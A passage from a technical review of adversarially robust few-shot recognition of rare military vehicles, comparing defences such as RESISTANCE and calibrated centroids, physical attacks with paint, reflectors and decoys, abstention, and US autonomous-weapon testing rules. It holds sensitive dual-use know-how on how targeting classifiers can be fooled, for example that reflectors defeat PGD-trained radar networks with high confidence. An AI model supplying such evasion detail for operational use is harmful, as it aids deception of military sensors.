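Combining the existing scores does not give the missing one either. MSMC reached 98.56% at five shots with an extractor that had not trained on attacked images. FACTUAL reached 89.6% under PGD, but its network had trained on attacked images of the same vehicles it was tested on. Under attack, the accuracy of undefended few-shot learners falls to zero on photographs, but undefended radar networks range from almost unaffected to completely fooled at the same small attack budget, so even how well a few-shot radar recogniser would withstand attack without a defence is unknown.

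## Whether the methods suit vehicles seen only a few times

A recogniser for rare vehicles may work under none of the conditions in the photograph benchmarks. The benchmarks supply dozens of varied base classes and draw the novel classes from the same collection. The attacker makes only small changes to pixels, and every query belongs to one of five listed classes.

### Eight base classes instead of 64

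Mini-ImageNet's 64 base classes allow

64 × 63 × 62 × 61 × 60 / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 7,624,512

different sets of five classes for training episodes. Eight vehicles allow 56. Any given pair of the eight appears together in 20 of those 56 sets, so the network meets the same comparison in more than a third of its episodes. With 64 classes, a given pair comes up about once in 200 episodes.

New images vary the episodes but add no new distinctions between classes. Eight classes form only 28 pairs, and their average features differ in at most seven independent directions. A network can do well in every episode by learning what separates these eight vehicles, even if it discards details that would matter only for a ninth. Robust training probably makes this worse, since robust networks seem to keep fewer distinctions between images.

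Training on all base classes at once has the same problem, because a network that learns to tell eight vehicles apart also has only 28 pairs of classes to learn from. With so few classes, finding more base classes may matter more than choosing between the two kinds of training.

Subramanya and Pirsiavash tested the same method on collections with different numbers of base classes. The table gives 5-shot accuracy for a ResNet-18 with calibrated centroids, under 20-step PGD at 8/255.

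| Collection | Base classes | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet | 64 | 61.30% | 33.41% |
| CIFAR-FS | 64 | 64.36% | 39.13% |
| CUB (birds) | 100 | 71.51% | 44.33% |
| TieredImageNet | 351 | 68.50% | 44.64% |

Robust accuracy is higher where there are more base classes, but the test classes also change from row to row. The two collections with 64 base classes differ by almost six points in robust accuracy, so the number of base classes cannot be the only cause. All four collections have far more than eight base classes.

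Adding the 40 civilian vehicles of ATRNet-STAR to eight military ones would raise the number of possible five-class sets from 56 to 1,712,304. Cars and trucks have wheels, cabs and flat sides, so some of the features that separate them should also help separate military vehicles. A radar network could learn about speckle and bright reflections from ships and aircraft, but telling a ship from a tank is easy, and learning to do it helps little with telling two tanks apart. If the 40 added classes were ships and aircraft, only 19% of random five-class episodes would contain two or more of the military vehicles. The trainer could avoid this by drawing each episode's classes from a single category.

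Mixing collections also creates a shortcut. If the military images come from one radar and the civilian images from another, the network can separate the two groups by how each radar's images look. Drawing each episode from a single radar removes that shortcut, whereas ordinary training on all classes at once would leave it in place.

### Look-alike classes

Vehicles of the same kind resemble one another much more than the snails, beds and telephones of CIFAR-FS do. CUB, a collection of bird species, is the nearest equivalent among the photograph tests. Subramanya and Pirsiavash included it partly to test whether similarity between base and novel classes helps or hurts robustness.

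Calibrated centroids seem to help. On CUB, their 5-shot robust accuracy was 44.33%, compared with 37.10% for adversarial querying. At one shot, the scores were 32.18% and 28.23%. The same method was 11 points more robust on CUB than on Mini-ImageNet, even though CUB has only about 59 photographs per species, a tenth of what Mini-ImageNet has per class. Features that separate 100 bird species under adversarial attack apparently remain useful for other species.

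The lead over adversarial querying comes from the classifier. With a linear classifier on the same extractor, ordinary adversarial training scored 37.06%, almost the same as adversarial querying. Calibration moves a new truck's centre towards similar base vehicles, and the bird test does not measure how often this would cause confusion.

The test also rarely requires a model to tell close relatives among the novel species apart. If each of the 50 test species had two near look-alikes among the other 49, a random 5-way task would include at least one of the query's look-alikes only 16% of the time. A deployed recogniser has to consider every look-alike on its list for every image.

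Bird species also differ in plumage, which is fairly constant within a species. Crews can repaint a vehicle, so colour and markings are unreliable features for a network to learn. The CUB result therefore supports training on related vehicles, but it gives no estimate of how often an attacker could make the network mistake one truck for the most similar type.

### From one collection to another

In the tests above, the base and novel classes come from the same collection. Dong and colleagues also trained on one collection and tested on another. The table shows 5-shot accuracy on clean images and under AutoAttack, in per cent. The last row shows RESISTANCE's scores when trained and tested on the same collection.

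| Method | Mini-ImageNet to CIFAR-FS | Mini-ImageNet to FC100 | CIFAR-FS to Mini-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial querying | 61.05 / 30.97 | 47.66 / 19.45 | 56.90 / 14.20 |
| All classes at once (2022) | 60.86 / 42.03 | 45.91 / 30.79 | 50.73 / 30.17 |
| TROBA | 62.44 / 43.75 | 45.51 / 31.56 | 52.46 / 26.92 |
| RESISTANCE | 64.13 / 50.26 | 47.88 / 35.45 | 56.04 / 34.96 |
| RESISTANCE, same collection | 74.83 / 58.76 | 51.69 / 34.66 | 68.79 / 50.52 |

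RESISTANCE loses 8.5 points of robust accuracy when trained on Mini-ImageNet and tested on CIFAR-FS. When trained on CIFAR-FS and tested on Mini-ImageNet, it loses 15.6 points and classifies about a third of attacked queries correctly. With one image per class, it scores 21.65% in this second setting, barely above guessing.

The difference between the two directions may come from image size. CIFAR-FS images are 32 pixels wide and Mini-ImageNet images are 84, so a network trained on the smaller images was not trained on the finer detail that an attacker can alter in the larger ones. Dong and colleagues did not isolate the cause. If image size is the reason, an operator should prefer base images at least as sharp as those of the rare vehicle.

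Training on Mini-ImageNet gave higher robust accuracy on FC100 than training on FC100 itself, though by less than one percentage point. This makes sense because FC100's base classes were chosen to be unlike its test classes. Base images from the same source as the test images may be no better than images from elsewhere if they show the wrong kinds of object.

Clean accuracy would have been a poor basis for choosing a method. In the transfer from CIFAR-FS to Mini-ImageNet, adversarial querying has the highest clean accuracy of the four methods but the lowest robust accuracy, below the 20% expected from guessing. An operator who tested recognisers on a new sensor using only unaltered images could easily pick the method that is least accurate under attack.

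All of these collections contain colour photographs of animals and everyday objects, so they differ only mildly. In Inkawhich's radar tests, a change of background or viewing angle lowered accuracy much further, even without an attacker.

### Pixels, paint and reflectors

The budget of 8/255 describes an opponent who can edit an image after the sensor records it and before the recogniser processes it. Opponents in the field rarely have that access, but they can paint a vehicle, cover it, attach objects to it or put out a decoy. These changes are often large and obvious, but they affect only part of the image and have to work from angles the opponent cannot choose.

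Robustness to small changes everywhere does not imply robustness to a large change in one place. In the earlier example of a feature that sums 7,056 pixels, the class centres lay at 0 and 4, with the boundary at 2. Suppose paint changes 350 pixels, about 5% of the image, by half the brightness range in the direction that helps the opponent. The feature moves by

350 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 1.75

and a query at the centre of class A stays just on the right side. Robust training then drops the 6,056 weak pixels, which leaves the centres at 0 and 3 and the boundary at 1.5. The small-change attack now moves the feature by only 0.3. But if the paint covers 350 of the 1,000 remaining pixels, it still moves the feature by 1.75, and the same query crosses the boundary. Training against one threat has made the feature weaker against the other.

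On radar images, Peng and colleagues found that PGD training did no such harm but gave almost no protection against added reflectors. Averaged over eight undefended networks, adding three reflectors fooled the network on 87.2% of images, and PGD changes of comparable average size did so on 53.8%. After a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, these rates fell to 62.7% and 7.6%. Routine smoothing may therefore remove much of the threat that PGD training addresses but leave most of the threat from reflectors. However, the PGD budget was only about 1.4/255, and the attack was not designed to survive the filter, as a careful opponent's would be.

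A decoy is a different problem because nobody has altered an image of the vehicle. If an inflatable tank looks like a tank, a recogniser that labels it a tank has classified its appearance correctly. Robust accuracy does not measure this kind of deception, and more robust features would not prevent it. The operator would need other evidence, such as heat, movement or data from a second sensor.

Some findings should still carry over to physical threats. Whatever the opponent changes, a classifier fitted to a few clean images cannot make fragile features robust, so the robustness must come from the base classes. FCert's guarantee also holds, because it covers an opponent who replaces a limited number of support images with anything, including photographs of a decoy. The robust accuracies and the guarantees for altered queries do not carry over, because they apply only to changes within a pixel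 budget.

Adversarial querying could attack the queries with simulated reflectors or painted patches instead of PGD, so that the model learns features that resist them. Training on reflectors helped in tests by Peng and colleagues, but every vehicle had hundreds of training images, and one with five would probably fare worse. Training on reflectors also lowered accuracy under PGD, so the operator would have to train against every threat that matters.

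### Unlisted vehicles and unequal classes

A nearest-prototype classifier assigns every query to one of its known classes, so it always misidentifies a vehicle that belongs to none of them. The usual remedy is to set a maximum distance from the prototype, beyond which the system reports an unknown vehicle. To choose that distance, the operator needs to know how much images of each class vary, which one photograph cannot show and five show only roughly. The operator could estimate this variation from similar base classes, just as calibrated centroids use those classes' averages.

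An opponent can then also try to make a listed vehicle look unknown or an unlisted one look familiar. Standard robust accuracy counts the first as an ordinary error if the system can answer "unknown", but doesn't measure the second. Khan and Krawczyk's defect detector, tested on a related task, did only modestly better than guessing under an attack designed to account for its defence.

Unequal data puts rare vehicles at a further disadvantage. Suppose each of d features varies independently around its class average with standard deviation σ. If a class's prototype is the average of k images, the squared distance from a query of that class to the prototype is on average

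dσ²(1 + 1/k)

The 1 comes from the variation of the query itself and the 1/k from the error in the prototype. In a standard episode, k is the same for every class, so the errors affect all the distances equally and cancel out. They no longer cancel when a rare vehicle competes with a common one that has thousands of images and an almost exact prototype. A query showing the rare vehicle is then closer on average to the common vehicle's prototype than to its own, unless the true class centres are at least

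σ√(d/k)

apart. With 2,560 features, as in the MetaOptNet that Agarwal and colleagues examined, that distance is 51σ with one image of the rare vehicle, 23σ with five and 16σ with ten. Real features are not independent, which reduces the effect, but its direction is the same. The bias also leaves images of the rare vehicle nearer the boundary, where a smaller attack is enough.

An operator with a reasonable estimate of σ can correct for the bias by subtracting dσ²/k from each squared distance. A network trained jointly on common and rare vehicles may have a similar bias that is harder to remove. Shaya's radar tests showed such a bias against vehicles that had no training images at the test angle.

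Rare vehicles are often rare among the queries too. Suppose 10 of 1,000 unaltered images show the rare type, and the recogniser identifies nine of them but also labels 2% of the other 990 as the rare type. Only nine of its about 29 reports of the rare type are then correct. A balanced episode, with 15 queries from each class, would not reveal how many of these reports are false.

### What 50% means for 100 images

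RESISTANCE scored about 50% robust accuracy on 5-shot Mini-ImageNet. If an opponent altered 100 images, 20 of each of five vehicle types, a recogniser with the same accuracy on vehicles would misidentify about 50 of them.

The consequences depend on which errors the recogniser makes. Suppose one of the five types is armed and the other four are harmless. If the errors are spread evenly across types and wrong answers, the recogniser misses ten of the 20 armed vehicles and reports ten harmless ones as armed. An opponent who wanted false alarms could try to make the recogniser report all 40 misclassified harmless vehicles as armed. Only ten of its 50 reports of an armed vehicle would then be correct. Forty false alarms is the upper limit, because forcing a particular wrong answer is harder than causing any error.

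Letting the system abstain can help. Suppose it classifies 100 images and withholds its 40 least confident answers, 30 of which are wrong. Of the 60 answers left, 40 are right, so accuracy rises from 50% on all the images to 67% on those 60. If a human reviewer then names 36 of the 40 withheld vehicles correctly, 76 of the 100 images end up with the right name. The reviewer never sees the 20 wrong answers that the system didn't withhold.

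Abstention works only if the system is less confident when it is wrong, and an attack can make it confident in wrong answers. Peng and colleagues measured networks' average confidence in their wrong answers under attack. For the PGD-trained network, it was 66.6% under PGD but 85.3% under three added reflectors, which means that at least half of the wrong answers under the reflector attack had a confidence of 70% or more.

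That network classified only 10.9% of images correctly against three reflectors. It would misclassify about 89 of 100 attacked images, and at least 45 of those wrong answers would pass a 70% threshold. Even if all 11 correct answers also passed, only about one in five accepted answers would be right. A threshold that an operator tuned on PGD attacks could therefore give false reassurance against another kind of attack.

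Human review is most promising against small pixel changes, since the perturbation budget is meant to keep the picture recognisable to a person. It is weaker against camouflage and decoys, which are meant to fool people. Few reviewers will know a vehicle that has been recorded only five times, and radar images are hard to read without training. A reviewer who sees the system's answer first may also just accept it. Showing the query beside the support images of several candidate vehicles would let the reviewer compare them.

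### What the US testing rules require

If the recogniser helps a US weapon select targets, it also falls under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), which covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The directive excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons, so it probably wouldn't apply to software that only sorts photographs for analysts.

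Testing must provide sufficient confidence that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Systems that use AI must also withstand adversarial attacks and spoofing. If a weapon cannot complete an engagement as its commander and operator intend, it must stop or ask the operator for further input. In effect, a recogniser must sometimes abstain.

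A fixed attack such as AutoAttack covers only part of this, because an adaptive adversary would study the whole system, including any filter or abstention rule, and would use paint or decoys if they worked better than pixel changes. The directive gives no accuracy figure or pixel budget for such tests, but it makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out that the 2023 revision replaced "ensure" with "provide sufficient confidence", which softened the requirement.

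Even the softer standard is hard to meet for a rare vehicle. If only five images exist and all go into the support set, none remain for testing. With ten, the operator could adapt on five and test on the other five, but a recogniser with a true accuracy of 55% would get all five right about one time in 20. To show at least 90% accuracy with 95% confidence, the operator would need 29 independent test images and no errors. Simulated images could enlarge the test set, but the result would then depend on how realistic they are.

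The rules also limit how quickly an operator can add a vehicle. Changes made after initial operational testing need their own testing. An autonomous weapon that required senior approval needs it again if changes to its algorithms, intended targets or expected countermeasures take it outside the original approval. Getting permission to use a new class in such a weapon could take much longer than fitting the class to five photographs, which may take seconds.

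The 2023 text may no longer be current. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* also puts the deadline in early September. A limited news search found no report of a new version, though one may exist. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego asked how the department would limit unintended harm to Americans and allies during such a fast revision.

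The scope of the rules may also change. CSIS, another Washington think tank, favours treating the whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. That could bring recognition software under the directive even when it runs far from any weapon. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues for updating the existing definitions instead of replacing them.

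### The case for and the case against

An operator with five photographs of a vehicle will often have to use some recogniser, and undefended few-shot learners classify almost no attacked photographs correctly. Robust training happens before the rare vehicle appears, so it needs no extra photographs of it and adds little or no time when the operator fits the new class. Even after a change of image collection, RESISTANCE classified between a third and a half of attacked queries correctly with five images per class. For an analyst who treats the answers as suggestions and checks them, such a system is far more useful than one an opponent can defeat at will. Researchers can also add new threats to the training as they learn to simulate them.

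One argument against these methods is that they can lower accuracy on images no one has attacked. On 5-shot Mini-ImageNet, RESISTANCE has a clean accuracy of 68.79%, while an undefended MetaOptNet reached 78.12% in tests by Goldblum and colleagues. The networks and training differ, so it is uncertain how much accuracy the defence itself loses. The methods protect against an opponent who can edit the digital image, but such an opponent might be able to replace the image altogether. PGD training may give no protection against an opponent who can only change the vehicle, as in the reflector tests. A published robust accuracy could even do harm if it persuades people to trust answers they would otherwise have checked, about a vehicle with too few images for anyone to test the claim.

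Whether these methods are suitable therefore depends largely on where the opponent can intervene. If images pass through networks or suppliers the opponent could tamper with, small pixel changes are a real threat and the photograph results are relevant, though probably optimistic. If the opponent can reach only the vehicle, the operator would do better to train against simulated physical changes and put any remaining effort into getting more images from other angles.
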